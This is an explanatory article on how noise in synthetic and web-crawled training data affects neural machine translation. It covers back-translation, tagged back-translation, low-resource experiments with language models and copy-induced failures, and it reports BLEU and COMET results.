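# Noisy Synthetic Data and Adversarial Training in Neural Machine Translation

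## How translation models are trained, and where noise enters

In neural machine translation, a single neural network learns to translate from pairs of sentences, one in each language. Most language pairs have never had enough of these examples. Since about 2015, researchers have created more by taking text that exists in only one language, translating it with a model, and training on the resulting pairs. This synthetic data contains the model's mistakes. The finished system also encounters other kinds of errors in the text it is given, because people mistype, speech recognisers transcribe words incorrectly, and occasionally someone alters a sentence to make the system fail. Researchers call all of this "noise". They disagree about how much harm it does and whether training on damaged text makes a model better at translating damaged text.

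### The model and its training loss

Most of the older experiments on these questions used an encoder-decoder model, a design that Tan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Machine Translation*, set out in a review of the field. An encoder network reads the source sentence and turns it into lists of numbers. A decoder network then writes the translation from left to right. At each step it computes a probability for every word in its vocabulary, given the source sentence and the words it has already written. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole translation. With x for the source sentence and y for a translation of T words:

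P(y|x) = P(y₁|x) · P(y₂|y₁, x) · … · P(y_T|y₁ … y_T₋₁, x)

Training adjusts the network's parameters so that the translations in the data become probable. The quantity it lowers, the loss, is the negative logarithm of that product, which turns into a sum over the target words:

−log P(y|x) = −Σₜ log P(yₜ|y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x)

Suppose the human translation has "Thursday" at some position. If the model gave "Thursday" a probability of 0.5 there, the word adds 0.69 to the loss. If the model gave it 0.01, the word adds 4.6, and the next update changes the parameters more.

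The training objective has a term for each target word, and the source sentence enters only as a condition. If the target side of a training pair contains a mistake, training therefore pushes the model to reproduce it, whereas if the mistake is on the source side, the model is trained to produce a correct sentence from faulty input. Much of the argument about synthetic data stems from this asymmetry.

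Finding a trained model's single most probable translation would take too long, so most systems use beam search, which keeps a handful of the most probable partial translations at each step and extends those. The alternative is sampling, which draws each word at random according to the model's probabilities. Sampled text is more varied and contains more errors.

The "words" a translation model processes are usually subword tokens. No fixed list of whole words can cover every name and compound, so *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units* (2015) adapted a data-compression method, byte pair encoding. The algorithm starts with single characters, counts every pair of neighbouring symbols within words, merges the most frequent pair into a new symbol, and repeats this a set number of times. Frequent words end up as one token and rare words as several. A misspelling can therefore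 change how a word is split. "Thursday" may well be a single token, while "Thrusday" is split into fragments that the model has seldom seen together.

### What a BLEU point is worth

A sentence has many good translations, which makes scoring awkward. The standard shortcut for two decades was BLEU, which Papineni, Roukos and colleagues (2002), in *BLEU*, defined as overlap with one or more human reference translations. For n from 1 to 4, the program takes every run of n words in the machine's output and computes the share that also occurs in a reference, pₙ. It credits a repeated run only as often as some reference contains it: an output of seven times "the", against "The cat is on the mat", gets 2/7 for single words. The score is the geometric mean of the four shares times a brevity penalty:

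BLEU = BP · (p₁p₂p₃p₄)^¼

BP is 1 if the output is longer than the reference and e^(1−r/c) otherwise, where c and r are the total lengths of the output and the reference over the whole test set. Researchers usually multiply the BLEU score by 100 and report it in BLEU points.

A BLEU score depends as much on the reference translations as on the system. In the original BLEU experiments, the same human translator scored 34.7 against four references and 25.7 against two. *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (Post, 2018) found the same effect with a commercial English-to-Finnish system, which scored 22.04 with one reference and 25.25 with two. Changing how the scoring script splits off punctuation and compounds moved scores by about a point on average and by up to 1.8. Post also pointed out that the widely used 2014 English–German test set exists in two versions, with 2,737 and 3,004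 sentences, and that many papers do not specify which they used. Scores for a single sentence can vary even more. *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows one machine translation whose BLEU ranges from nearly 0 to nearly 100 depending on the reference, with the best human reference giving the lowest score.

"One BLEU point better" means little until one knows the test set, the scoring script and what the researchers compared. *Navigating the Metrics Maze* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) used 6,530 pairs of systems that people had also judged to measure how often people preferred the system with the higher score. At a difference of 1.06 BLEU, they did so about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement also depends heavily on how closely the systems are related. A two-point difference matched human preference about 90% of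 the time when one system was an improved version of the other, but only about 55% of the time when the systems came from different teams. This is somewhat reassuring for the experiments on noise, since most of them compare one system with and without a change in its training.

COMET, the other common metric, is itself a trained neural network. Rei, Stewart and colleagues (2020), in *COMET*, started from a language model pretrained on many languages, fed it the source, the machine's translation and the reference, and trained it to predict human judgements. Because it compares learned representations, a good paraphrase need not lose points for sharing few words with the reference. Its differences are also numerically smaller. From the fitted curves of Kocmi and colleagues, for COMET's 2022 version:

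| Agreement with human preference | BLEU difference needed | COMET difference needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| 70% | 1.39 | 0.35 |
| 80% | 2.34 | 0.56 |
| 90% | never reached | 0.94 |

COMET has flaws too. *Pitfalls and Outlooks in Using COMET* (2024) reports that a model trained to maximise COMET can end up producing "universal translations", sentences that score well whatever the source was. In the 2025 competition at the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which supplies most of the field's test sets, one system came first on automatic scores in all but one language pair but did considerably worse than the top systems with human judges (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*). Large language models acting as judges now do better than either COMET or BLEU. *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan team, 2026) reprints WMT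 results for 2026 in which the best of these judges had an average correlation with human scores of about 0.83, against 0.74 for COMET's 2022 version and 0.73 for a variant of BLEU. Most of the older work on noise reports only BLEU, and a gain of half a BLEU point is very weak evidence of better translation.

### Back-translation and forward translation

Parallel text, in which each sentence is paired with its human translation, is scarcer than monolingual text because someone has to translate it. For English and German, a well-supplied pair, the 2015 WMT data contained 4.2 million parallel sentences, 160 million monolingual German sentences and 118 million monolingual English ones. For Turkish and English, a 2014 competition provided 320,000 usable sentence pairs, many of them from TED talks, while a standard English news archive had 177 million sentences.

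Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2016) worked with those figures when they brought back-translation into neural translation in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*. Researchers had already tried it on phrase-based systems, the statistical systems that neural networks replaced, where it mostly helped to adapt a system to a new subject. To build an English-to-German model, one first trains a German-to-English model on the parallel data. That model translates monolingual German sentences into English, and each machine-made English sentence is paired with its German original to form a training example. The final model trains on a mixture of real and synthetic pairs, with no labels to distinguish them. Sennrich and colleagues back-translated 3.6 million German sentences, which took about a week on one graphics processor.

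With back-translation, their English-to-German model improved from 22.8 to 25.7 BLEU on the 2015 test set. They also tried pairing the German sentences with an empty placeholder instead of English, which reached only 23.2, so even faulty source sentences added more than two points. German to English gained 3.6 to 3.7 points. Some of the benefit was fluency, which German compounds test well because the model has to assemble them from tokens (Bürger|rechts|schutzes, for "civil rights protections"). Of the assembled words that did not appear in the parallel data, 75% were natural German without back-translation and 83% with it.

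New English text explains only part of the gain from back-translation. For Turkish to English, back-translated news added 2.7 points on average, but back-translating the English side of the existing parallel data, which contains no new English, added 1.7. Sennrich and colleagues took this as a sign that synthetic sources also keep a model from memorising a small training set.

They also ran a first test of how back-translation errors affect the final model. They used three back-translators, the best 6 BLEU points above the worst, to produce synthetic data from the same German text. The final models differed by only 0.6 to 0.7 points, and even the worst back-translator gave a gain of more than two points over training without back-translation. This suggests that models can tolerate many errors in the source text, at least in the range tested. All three back-translators were decent for their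 day, however, so the experiment does not show what happens with a really bad one.

Forward translation turns the procedure round. One starts from monolingual text in the source language, and a model writes the target side. If the model that writes is also the one that trains on the result, researchers speak of self-distillation. An invented sentence shows the difference, for a model that is to translate German into English:

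| Kind of pair | German source | English target |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | Die Bank hat am Donnerstag die Zinsen erneut erhöht. | The bank raised interest rates again on Thursday. |
| Back-translation | Die Bank hat am Dienstag die Zinsen erhöht. *(machine)* | The bank raised interest rates again on Thursday. *(human)* |
| Forward translation | Die Bank hat am Donnerstag die Zinsen erneut erhöht. *(human)* | The bank has increased the interests on Tuesday. *(machine)* |

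The back-translated pair has source noise, because the machine wrote *Dienstag* (Tuesday) instead of *Donnerstag* (Thursday) and omitted the German word for "again". Training on this pair makes the model somewhat more likely to mistranslate *Dienstag* as "Thursday" and to add "again" where the source doesn't have it, but the English it learns to produce was written by a person. The forward-translated pair has correct German and target noise, so the loss falls as the model becomes more likely to produce faulty English such as "has increased the interests on Tuesday".

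Sennrich and colleagues expected back-translation to be the more robust of the two for this reason, but they did not run the comparison. Source noise can still do harm despite the asymmetry, and how regular the errors are may matter as much as how many there are. If the reverse model confuses the two weekdays once in a thousand sentences, the correct pairs far outnumber the bad one, but if it confuses them every time, the final model has plenty of evidence for a false rule.

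### Three things called noise

The word covers situations that call for different remedies, and papers often slide between them.

Errors in the training pairs, whether source noise or target noise, affect the model during training, before anyone uses it. Some of these errors come from machine-written text. For example, one sampled back-translation in *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) opens with "Mr President", which is not in the original. The main question about training noise is whether it makes the finished model better or worse at translating ordinary, clean sentences.

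Even a model trained on clean data has to handle errors that users make after training, such as "teh bank rasied rates". Typos, slang and missing accents that people produce themselves are called natural noise. Artificial noise is inserted by a program, for instance by swapping neighbouring letters, and is popular because it is easy to produce. It may not resemble what people write, a problem researchers have worked on since Belinkov and Bisk showed in 2018 how badly both kinds of noise hurt the translation models of the time.

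Noise can also be deliberate. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered slightly to make the model fail. A typo exposes a weakness in the model only by chance, whereas an attacker, or a researcher acting as one, tries many small changes against the model and keeps the one that works. A model can therefore do well on average over random typos and still fail on nearly every sentence that an attacker has altered in this way.

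Two training methods address these last two problems. Noise training means training on inputs that a program has corrupted at random, without using the model. Adversarial training means training on adversarial examples generated against the model being trained. Some papers also call noise training "adversarial training", which has caused confusion because the two methods differ in how much computation they need and in what they protect against.

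Noise training and back-translation have separate literatures, but both pair a flawed source sentence with a clean human target. In noise training the source has added typos, while in back-translation it is a clumsy machine translation. If training on one kind of pair teaches a model to handle errors in its input, training on the other might too.

### Small models then, large language models now

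The founding experiments in this literature used small models. Sennrich and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which read a sentence one token at a time. The transformer, which replaced these networks after 2017, had 213 million parameters in its larger original version. Both kinds of model were trained from scratch, starting with random parameters, so everything they learned about either language came from the sentence pairs in their training data.

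Large language models now do much of the translating. They first learn to predict the next token in enormous amounts of mostly monolingual text, and some are then trained on sentence pairs. GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, about 800 times as many as that transformer. Most of the 36 entries at WMT in 2025 used language models, usually after further training on translation. Kocmi and colleagues found that Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best system overall. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (Wu, Troshin and colleagues, 2026) describes an entry in which language models write candidate translations and then vote on pairs of them.

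Specialised translation models now start from language models too. *Scaling Model and Data for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) reports that translation models built on open language models clearly outperform NLLB, Meta's encoder-decoder system for 200 languages. On the 2026 WMT data, *Hy-MT3* reports scores out of 100 of 89.5 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol, 85.6 for Tencent's largest Hy-MT3 model, which is built for translation, and 66.5 for Microsoft Translator. These scores use Tencent's own metric, but GPT-6.1-Sol also leads Microsoft Translator by about 15 points on a second metric in the same comparison. Averaged over four benchmarks, the largest Hy-MT3 model scored higher on both metrics than every general-purpose model tested that answered without first reasoning at length.

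None of this makes the older results wrong. Training a small model from scratch is still the clearest way to see what a given kind of noise does, because the experimenter controls every sentence the model learns from. But a finding that noise lowers such a model's score by three points may not hold for a model already trained on a large part of the web, typos included.

Some researchers hold that errors in synthetic data are harmless or even useful, because they force a model to cope with varied input. Others hold that a model learns falsehoods and bad habits from them that it would not learn from clean data. The effect of scale is also disputed, since random errors might cancel out as data and models grow, while repeated errors might only be learned more thoroughly. It is also unclear whether robustness has to be trained deliberately, through corrupted or adversarial examples, or comes with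 large-scale pretraining. Kocmi and colleagues found that the best systems at WMT in 2025, which had that pretraining, still struggled with non-standard input.

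## The case that back-translated data helps, even when it is noisy

Sennrich and colleagues had found that a translation model tolerates many errors on the source side of its training pairs. In 2018, Sergey Edunov and three colleagues at Facebook deliberately damaged the synthetic source sentences, and their models improved. Their paper, *Understanding Back-Translation at Scale*, is the best-known evidence that noise in synthetic data can help. Researchers still disagree about why it helped, and the reason matters in practice because the same kind of damage makes a model worse when there is very little parallel data.

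### Five ways to write the source side

Edunov and colleagues trained a German-to-English model on 5.2 million sentence pairs and used it to translate German news into English. They then trained English-to-German models on the real pairs plus 24 million synthetic ones. These models differed only in how the first model had generated the synthetic English.

Besides beam search and sampling, they tried greedy search, which takes the most probable word at every step, and top-10 sampling, which draws only from the ten most likely words. The fifth method added noise to the output of beam search by deleting words with probability 0.1, replacing words with a filler token with probability 0.1, and shuffling the words so that none moved more than three places. One sentence about fairness in politics came out as "conflicting BLANK interpretations BLANK are of not BLANK based on the political debate".

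| Synthetic data added | Average BLEU, 2013–2017 test sets | Perplexity of the English source |
|---|---|---|
| None (human-written English) | 31.00 | 75 |
| Beam search | 31.78 | 72 |
| Greedy search | 31.96 | – |
| Top-10 sampling | 32.94 | 87 |
| Beam search plus noise | 33.43 | 2,824 |
| Sampling | 33.51 | 500 |

Beam search, the usual choice at the time, added less than a point. Sampling and noise added about two and a half.

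The perplexities come from a separate language model trained on human English. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per word, so a value of 75 means the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 75 equally likely words. Beam-search English was slightly more predictable than English written by people, and Edunov and colleagues based their explanation on this difference. Where several translations are possible, beam search always favours the most likely one, so the synthetic sources are very regular. A translation model can fit such regular pairs without learning much from them. The translation model's perplexity on the beam-search pairs dropped below 2 after only five passes through the data. On this view, the model learns more from each sampled or noised pair because the source is harder to fit. It also gets used to reordered and substituted words, which occur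 in real text.

The numbers fit this account only loosely. Noised sources had nearly six times the perplexity of sampled ones but did not produce a better model. Noising also leaves gaps in sentences, which does not make the English more varied in any ordinary sense.

Edunov and colleagues compared back-translated data with real translations by starting with only 640,000 real pairs, then adding the German sentences from the rest of their parallel data. They paired these sentences either with their human-made English translations or with English sampled from a model trained on the 640,000 pairs. On news, the synthetic pairs raised BLEU by 2.2, which was 83% of the gain from the real pairs. On a held-out mixture of parliamentary proceedings, web text and some news commentary, they raised it by 2.7, or 67% of the gain from the real pairs. Back-translated news articles raised BLEU by 2.6 on the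 news test but only 1.2 on the mixture, so part of the benefit of back-translation comes simply from adding text on the right subject.

For their largest run, they back-translated all 226 million German news sentences they had and showed the model each real pair 16 times as often as each synthetic one. The model scored 35.0 BLEU on the 2014 test set. The best earlier system in their comparison that used only the public parallel data scored 29.2, and DeepL, a commercial service with its own high-quality parallel data, had reported 33.3. A combination of six such models came first in the WMT 2018 human evaluation.

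### Variety, or a label

A year later, David Grangier, one of the four, co-wrote a paper with a different explanation. In *Tagged Back-Translation*, Caswell, Chelba and Grangier (2019) argued that noise helps mainly by marking the source sentence as synthetic. Back-translated pairs contain good German, but they also contain flaws typical of machine translation, such as following the word order of the other language too closely. Missing and scrambled words make a synthetic source easy to recognise, and a model that can recognise these pairs can learn from their German without reproducing their flaws when it translates ordinary text. If so, any marker should work, so the three researchers put a reserved token in front of every back-translated source, left the words unchanged, and used no token when translating the test sets.

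They repeated the English–German experiment with 24 million sentences from beam search and a nearly identical noising recipe:

| Training data | Average BLEU, 2013–2018 test sets |
|---|---|
| Real pairs only | 32.05 |
| Real pairs + plain back-translations | 33.12 |
| Real pairs + noised back-translations | 34.70 |
| Real pairs + tagged back-translations | 34.83 |
| Real pairs + back-translations with tag and noise | 34.52 |
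| Plain back-translations alone | 31.20 |
| Noised back-translations alone | 30.28 |
| Noise on everything, real pairs included | 32.07 |
| Noise on everything, tag on back-translations | 33.53 |

The tag did as well as the noise, so a model can get the whole gain without any added variety. If noise worked through variety and the tag worked in some other way, the two gains should add up, but tag and noise together scored no higher than either alone.

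The lower half of the table distinguishes the explanations better. When the training data contains no real pairs, a marker for synthetic pairs is useless, but variety should still help. Noise instead lowered the score by almost a point, from 31.20 to 30.28. When Caswell and colleagues also added noise to the real pairs, it no longer marked the synthetic ones, and plain tags on the back-translations then recovered about a point and a half.

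Putting the tag in front of ordinary test sentences lowered the model's score by 2.9 BLEU on average and made it copy more English words into its German, about as many as the back-translated pairs contain. So the model had learned to translate in two slightly different ways, and the tag switched between them.

Results for other languages are similar but less consistent. For English to French, with 41 million real pairs, plain back-translations lowered the average score from 32.8 to 29.2, while tagged ones raised it to 34.1. Caswell and colleagues ran each of these settings only once and suspected a flaw in the set-up, since their scores were lower than those of Edunov and colleagues. For English to Romanian, with 0.6 million pairs, adding noise to the back-translations lowered the test score from 32.6 to 32.0, and tagging them raised it to 33.0. On the development set, however, the tagged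 model scored 1.1 points below plain back-translation, so the Romanian result is weak evidence for the tag. It does count against noise, which scored below plain back-translation on both sets.

Caswell and colleagues tested noise added to beam search output, but not the sampled sources that did equally well for Edunov and colleagues. Sampled English might also act as a label, since it is improbable enough for a model to detect, or its variety might itself help. *Generalizing Back-Translation in Neural Machine Translation* (2019) reports that on German and English news, restricted sampling, or switching off label smoothing in the back-translator, gave better final models than free sampling. Translation models usually train with label smoothing, which moves a little probability onto every word in the vocabulary, so a model that samples freely sometimes picks words unrelated to the sentence.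 One sampled back-translation in that paper adds a second sentence that the original does not contain. Edunov and colleagues, however, had found free sampling better than sampling from the ten most likely words. The two results are hard to reconcile, but both are compatible with the view that variety helps only while the translation stays roughly correct.

### What later tests made of the tag

Marie, Rubino and Fujita (2020), in *Tagged Back-translation Revisited*, asked what the tag protects a model from. They used the fact that many source sentences in WMT test sets are human translations of text first written in the target language. Such translated text, known as translationese, is simpler and more standardised than original writing, and so is machine-translated text. A model trained on millions of back-translations might therefore get better at translating translationese but worse at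 translating original writing.

Adding 25 million untagged back-translations from beam search to 5.2 million real German–English pairs raised the English-to-German BLEU score on the 2018 test set by 3.8 points for source sentences that were themselves translations, but lowered it by 5.9 for sentences originally written in English. With tagged back-translations, the gains were 4.3 and 0.8 points. The largest drop was on the 2014 English-to-French test set, where untagged back-translations lowered the score on original text by 12.1 points and tagged ones raised it by 1.5.

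With only 200,000 real pairs and a million back-translations, however, even untagged data improved results on every test set, for both original and translated sources, in one case by 21 points. Marie and colleagues call the tag's effect in this setting negligible, but it seems slightly larger than that. On original text, the tag added between 1.0 and 1.7 points on average in three of the four translation directions, and nothing in English to French.

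The BLEU losses on original text overstate the harm, perhaps by a lot. When the source is original writing, the reference is a human translation, with the stiffness of translated text, so a model that writes more natural German can lose points for it. *On the evaluation of machine translation systems trained with back translation* (2020), by Edunov, Ott and colleagues, reports that professional translators found back-translation better for both original and translated source text, mainly because the output was more fluent. Still, nobody in this exchange claims that a tag hurts, and it adds only one token per sentence.

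Large systems adopted tagging. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), the report on Meta's NLLB, describes using a separate tag for each of three kinds of secondary data, and compares this with using a single shared tag or none. Tags helped, and separate tags helped more. However, *Tag-less Back-Translation* (2019) describes a training method that separates synthetic from genuine data without tags, and that beat tagging by more than one BLEU point on low-resource languages. In those experiments, tagged training still worked with three times the original amount of synthetic data but began to get worse when more was added.

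The label account better explains why *added* noise helps. To learn from back-translations, a model needs some way to tell them apart from real sources, at least when it has enough real pairs for the distinction to be worth learning. This doesn't require scrambling the English.

### When parallel data is scarce

Whether sampling beats beam search depends on the amount of real data. When Edunov and colleagues repeated their comparison with less real data, sampling still did better with 640,000 pairs, but beam search did better with 80,000.

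A likely cause is the quality of the back-translator. It scored 28.3 BLEU on the 2012 test set when trained on 5 million sentence pairs, 24.3 with 640,000, and only 13.5 with 80,000. Sampling from the weakest model adds random errors to translations that already contain many. The final model also depends more on synthetic pairs when it has few real ones. With 5 million real pairs, it can learn from them which English words correspond to which German ones, and use back-translations mostly to improve its German. With 80,000, it has to learn much of that correspondence from the synthetic data, so a deleted or wrong source word removes information it needs.

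Back-translation doesn't help if the back-translator is too poor. Sennrich and colleagues had compared three decent back-translators. *Iterative Back-Translation for Neural Machine Translation* (Hoang, Koehn and colleagues, 2018) included a very poor one, made by stopping its training after about a seventh of one pass through the data. It translated English into German at 10.6 BLEU. A German-to-English model trained with its output scored 29.6 BLEU, the same as without synthetic data. Back-translators that scored 21.0 and 23.7 BLEU brought gains of 1.5 and 2.9 points. The poorest back-translations did no damage, which supports putting the errors on the source side, although this experiment also had plenty of real pairs.

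Better back-translations produce a better model, which can then produce better back-translations. In iterative back-translation, a German-to-English model translates German text, and an English-to-German model trains on the result. That improved model then translates English text to train a new German-to-English model, and the cycle can repeat. Each model learns to produce sentences that people wrote. Hoang and colleagues gained 0.5 to 1.1 BLEU from one repetition on English and German news. With 100,000 French–English sentence pairs, the first extra round added 0.4 BLEU for translation into English and 1.2 for translation into French, and the second added almost nothing.

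For this pair, replacing the neural back-translator with an old phrase-based one helped more than either repetition, raising the two scores by 1.6 and 2.0 points over ordinary back-translation. For Farsi it made almost no difference. *No Language Left Behind* also mixes in back-translations from statistical systems, which were often worse than the neural ones, and suggests that they help because they contain different mistakes.

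Tags also seem to matter when back-translation is repeated. In the Romanian experiments of Caswell and colleagues, another round improved the models trained with tagged or noised data by 0.7 and 1.0 points but did not change the untagged model. They saw no such effect for English to German and warned against reading much into it.

### Back-translation with a pretrained language model

All of these models started from random parameters. A language model already trained on a large part of the web might not need back-translation, or might benefit more from training directly on monolingual text. In *Back-Translation Still Matters*, Bathla, Singla and Singla (October 2026) tested this on languages that such models handle badly. Their main comparison used Llama 3.2, an open model from Meta with 3 billion parameters, on Swahili and Odia, an Indian language with its own script. They limited the data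 for each language to 1,000 parallel pairs, 40,000 monolingual sentences in English and 40,000 in that language.

They compared three ways of using the monolingual text:

- In continued pretraining, the model learns to predict the sentences word by word, as it did in its original training, and afterwards trains on the 1,000 pairs. Every sentence it learns to produce is given text, but the monolingual part teaches it nothing about translation.
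- In self-distillation, the model trains on its own forward translations of the monolingual sentences, for three cycles.
- In back-translation, a single model both writes the synthetic source sentences and learns to recover the originals from them.

The model trains on one batch of real pairs, then on four batches of monolingual sentences that it has just translated, and then switches translation direction. Since it always translates with its current parameters, this amounts to iterative back-translation with a new round at every batch. Gradients flow only through the step that recovers the original sentence, because the intermediate translation is treated as fixed input.

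The scores below are on Flores-200, a test set with human translations. XCOMET-XXL is a large trained metric from the COMET family, with scores out of 100.

| Training | English to Odia | Odia to English | English to Swahili | Swahili to English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8 | 17.0 | 35.1 | 59.2 |
| 1,000 pairs | 30.6 | 40.9 | 35.4 | 56.9 |
| 10,000 pairs | 37.9 | 47.1 | 45.5 | 58.5 |
| Continued pretraining, 1,000 pairs | 37.2 | 51.1 | 38.4 | 63.9 |
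| Self-distillation | not valid | 15.3 | 32.4 | 44.4 |
| Back-translation by sampling, 1,000 pairs | 39.0 | 38.9 | 53.2 | 56.2 |
| Back-translation by beam search, 1,000 pairs | 44.4 | 52.0 | 56.8 | 63.4 |

Beam search beat sampling in every case, as it had for Edunov and colleagues with 80,000 pairs. Bathla and colleagues sampled only from fairly probable words, so their sampling was much less random than Edunov's. The largest gains from beam search came in translation into English. To train that direction, the model has to write its intermediate sentences in Odia or Swahili, which it does badly, and random choices make them worse. Translation into English was slightly worse after back-translation with sampling than after plain training on the 1,000 pairs.

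With beam search, back-translation beat training on ten times as many parallel pairs in every comparison for both Odia and Swahili. It also beat continued pretraining in every comparison except Swahili to English on Flores-200, where it trailed by half a point. Its lead was large for translation into Odia and Swahili and mostly small for translation into English, which the model already handled well.

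The comparison holds the data equal but not the computation. A back-translation run with beam search took about 72 hours on eight graphics processors, while continued pretraining took about 12 hours on two, so back-translation used roughly 24 times as much processor time. It is unclear whether continued pretraining could catch up with more computation. For someone with 1,000 sentence pairs and no way to get more, the extra computing time may still be worthwhile.

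The gains over training on the 1,000 pairs alone extended to other languages and to a second model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Across Odia, Assamese, Sanskrit, Amharic and Swahili, back-translation by sampling improved XCOMET-XXL scores for translation into the low-resource language by 16% to 173%. Scores for translation into English typically rose by about 7%, but fell by 8% for Sanskrit with Qwen. Three annotators compared 110 translations each into Odia and Sanskrit without knowing which system had made them. All three ranked back-translation first and the model with 10,000 pairs second, though they did not judge continued pretraining.

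Self-distillation made the model worse in both Odia and Swahili. After three cycles of training to translate into Odia, 99% of the model's outputs contained no Odia script. Most were in English, and 22% copied the source. The untrained model must already have slipped into English fairly often when asked for Odia. Those slips became training targets, so the next cycle produced more of them. The score on ChrF++, a metric that mostly counts shared runs of characters, dropped from 7.2 to 0.5. XCOMET-XXL does not account for the language of the text it scores, and its scores for the same outputs were between 30 and 42, higher than the untrained model's score of about 20. This is why the table has no score for them. The Swahili outputs were in the right language, but the model still got worse by every measure.

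The lack of real pairs does not by itself explain why self-distillation failed. The other methods had 1,000 pairs, but Bathla and colleagues also ran back-translation without any, and it raised the ChrF++ score on their own Odia test set from 7.2 to 19.4. That is far below the 25.1 achieved with the 1,000 pairs alone, so back-translation cannot replace them. But starting from the same weak model and with no real pairs, arranging the data for back-translation more than doubled the score, while arranging it for self-distillation made it collapse.

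### Which side the machine should write

The practical rule is to use machine translations as the input and human sentences as the output the model learns to produce. The Odia collapse is the most dramatic evidence for this rule. *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* (Bogoychev and Sennrich, 2019) provides a more controlled test, comparing this arrangement (back-translation) with its reverse (forward translation) using good and bad translators. For Estonian to English, the model without synthetic data averaged 19.6 BLEU over two test sets. Back-translations from a very weak system, at 12 BLEU, raised the average to 20.3, while forward translations from a weak system, at 15 BLEU, lowered it to about 17.5. With better translators both methods helped, but back-translation helped far more, reaching 25.0 compared with 20.7 for forward translation.

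People also noticed the difference in the French-to-English part of the same study, where four native speakers rated translations from 1 to 5. On originally French text, the systems were about equally accurate, but the model trained with back-translations scored 4.05 for fluency, compared with 3.87 for the model without synthetic data and 3.60 for the one trained with forward translations. BLEU had mostly favoured forward translation on these sentences. Forward translation trains a model to produce machine output, so its translations read like machine output, and BLEU may not penalise this when the references are themselves translations.

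The rule has exceptions. Caswell and colleagues found that forward translation worked about as well as back-translation for English to Romanian, and that combining them worked better than either alone. *Enhanced back-translation for low resource neural machine translation using self-training* (2020) reports a model that trained on its own translations as targets and gained more than 10 BLEU points, more than doubling its score. Unlike the Odia model, it trained on real pairs at the same time, which presumably kept it from drifting. It also started out very weak, so the method can work even when the initial model is poor.

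The good side doesn't strictly have to be human-written, either. The main Odia collection that Bathla and colleagues used consists, according to its description, of sentences that Google's Gemini translated from English. Much of the "original" Odia that their model learned to produce was therefore machine output. So was the Odia in their own test set, which makes the scores on the human-translated Flores-200 safer to rely on. Back-translation still worked because Gemini's Odia is much better than what a 3-billion-parameter model could write. For Swahili, where the monolingual text came from news and the web, the gains were at least as convincing. The text a model learns to produce has to be better than what it already produces, and using human text is the usual way to ensure that.

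## The case that noisy and machine-made data does harm

Researchers who make their own synthetic data can keep its errors on the source side, but web text has errors on both the source and target sides. In 2018, two researchers doubled a German-to-English system's training data by adding raw web text, and the system's BLEU score fell by more than a third.

### Web noise, one kind at a time

In *On the Impact of Various Types of Noise on Neural Machine Translation*, Khayrallah and Koehn (2018) trained a small recurrent network on clean parallel text from the European Parliament, EU press releases and news commentary, about 83 million tokens per language. The network scored 27.2 BLEU. When they added the same amount of text from ParaCrawl, a collection of sentence pairs gathered automatically from multilingual websites, the network's score dropped to 17.3, while an older phrase-based system's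 score rose from 24.0 to 25.2.

They read 200 of the crawled pairs and found only 23% acceptable. In 41%, the two sentences were not translations of each other. Another 10% had German on both sides and 10% had English on both sides, and in 4% the target was an exact copy of the source. To find out which faults caused the damage, they simulated the main ones separately, adding each to the clean data in amounts from 5% to 100% of the clean data's size. The table gives the changes in BLEU.

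| Added to the clean pairs | Neural, 5% | Neural, 100% | Phrase-based, 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mismatched sentences | −0.7 | −1.9 | −0.6 |
| Shuffled words in the German source | −0.3 | −1.7 | −0.3 |
| Shuffled words in the English target | −0.2 | −1.1 | −1.1 |
| French source instead of German | −0.3 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| French target instead of English | −0.5 | −2.2 | −0.6 |
| English target copied to the source side | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.5 |
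| German source copied to the target side | −9.6 | −24.0 | −2.9 |
| Raw web crawl | +0.2 | −9.9 | +1.2 |

Most of these faults do surprisingly little harm. When as many mismatched sentence pairs were added as there were clean ones, making half the training pairs nonsense, the network lost less than two points. When half the target text was French, the network produced French only 6.7% of the time. Khayrallah and Koehn attribute this to subject matter, since the French pairs came from a different kind of text than the test sentences. Small amounts of very short segments, up to five words long, even helped a little.

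German sentences copied to the target side are the exception. At 5% they lowered the network's score by 9.6 points, and at 50% they lowered it to 3.2. English sentences copied to the source side did almost no harm. This is the most extreme case of the asymmetry between source noise and target noise. But shuffled words hurt the network slightly more in the source than in the target, so the side is not all that matters. The regularity of the noise matters too. A network can learn to copy perfectly, whereas random word orders and random wrong sentences mostly waste training because it cannot learn to reproduce them.

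### Why copying takes over

Copying is much easier than translating. A German sentence has many good English translations, so even a well-trained model spreads its probability over several possible next words, while the next word of a copy is certain. If the model gives each word of a 20-word translation a probability of 0.5, the loss for the sentence is 13.9. If it gives each word of a 20-word copy a probability of 0.99, the loss is 0.2. Training can therefore reduce the loss on the copied pairs to almost nothing.

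That alone should not make a model copy most of its input when only one training pair in 21 is a copy. The rest of the explanation is how the system searches for its output. After training with 5% noise, the model should give a probability of about 0.05 to opening with a German word and 0.95 to opening with an English one. But once it has written a German word, it is nearly certain to go on copying. The complete copy then has a probability of about 0.04, while any single English translation has a probability of about one in a million if it has 20 words, each with a probability of 0.5. Beam search looks for the most probable complete sentence, so it will choose the copy as long as the German opening stays among its candidates.

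The experiments fit this account. With 20% noise, 60% of the network's output sentences were exact copies of the German. During training, scores on held-out text rose at first, then fell as the network got better at copying. Khayrallah and Koehn also cite a 2018 study by Ott and colleagues, who found that copies made up less than 2% of a standard training set but appeared disproportionately often in beam search output. The problem was worse with wider beams, which keep more candidates.

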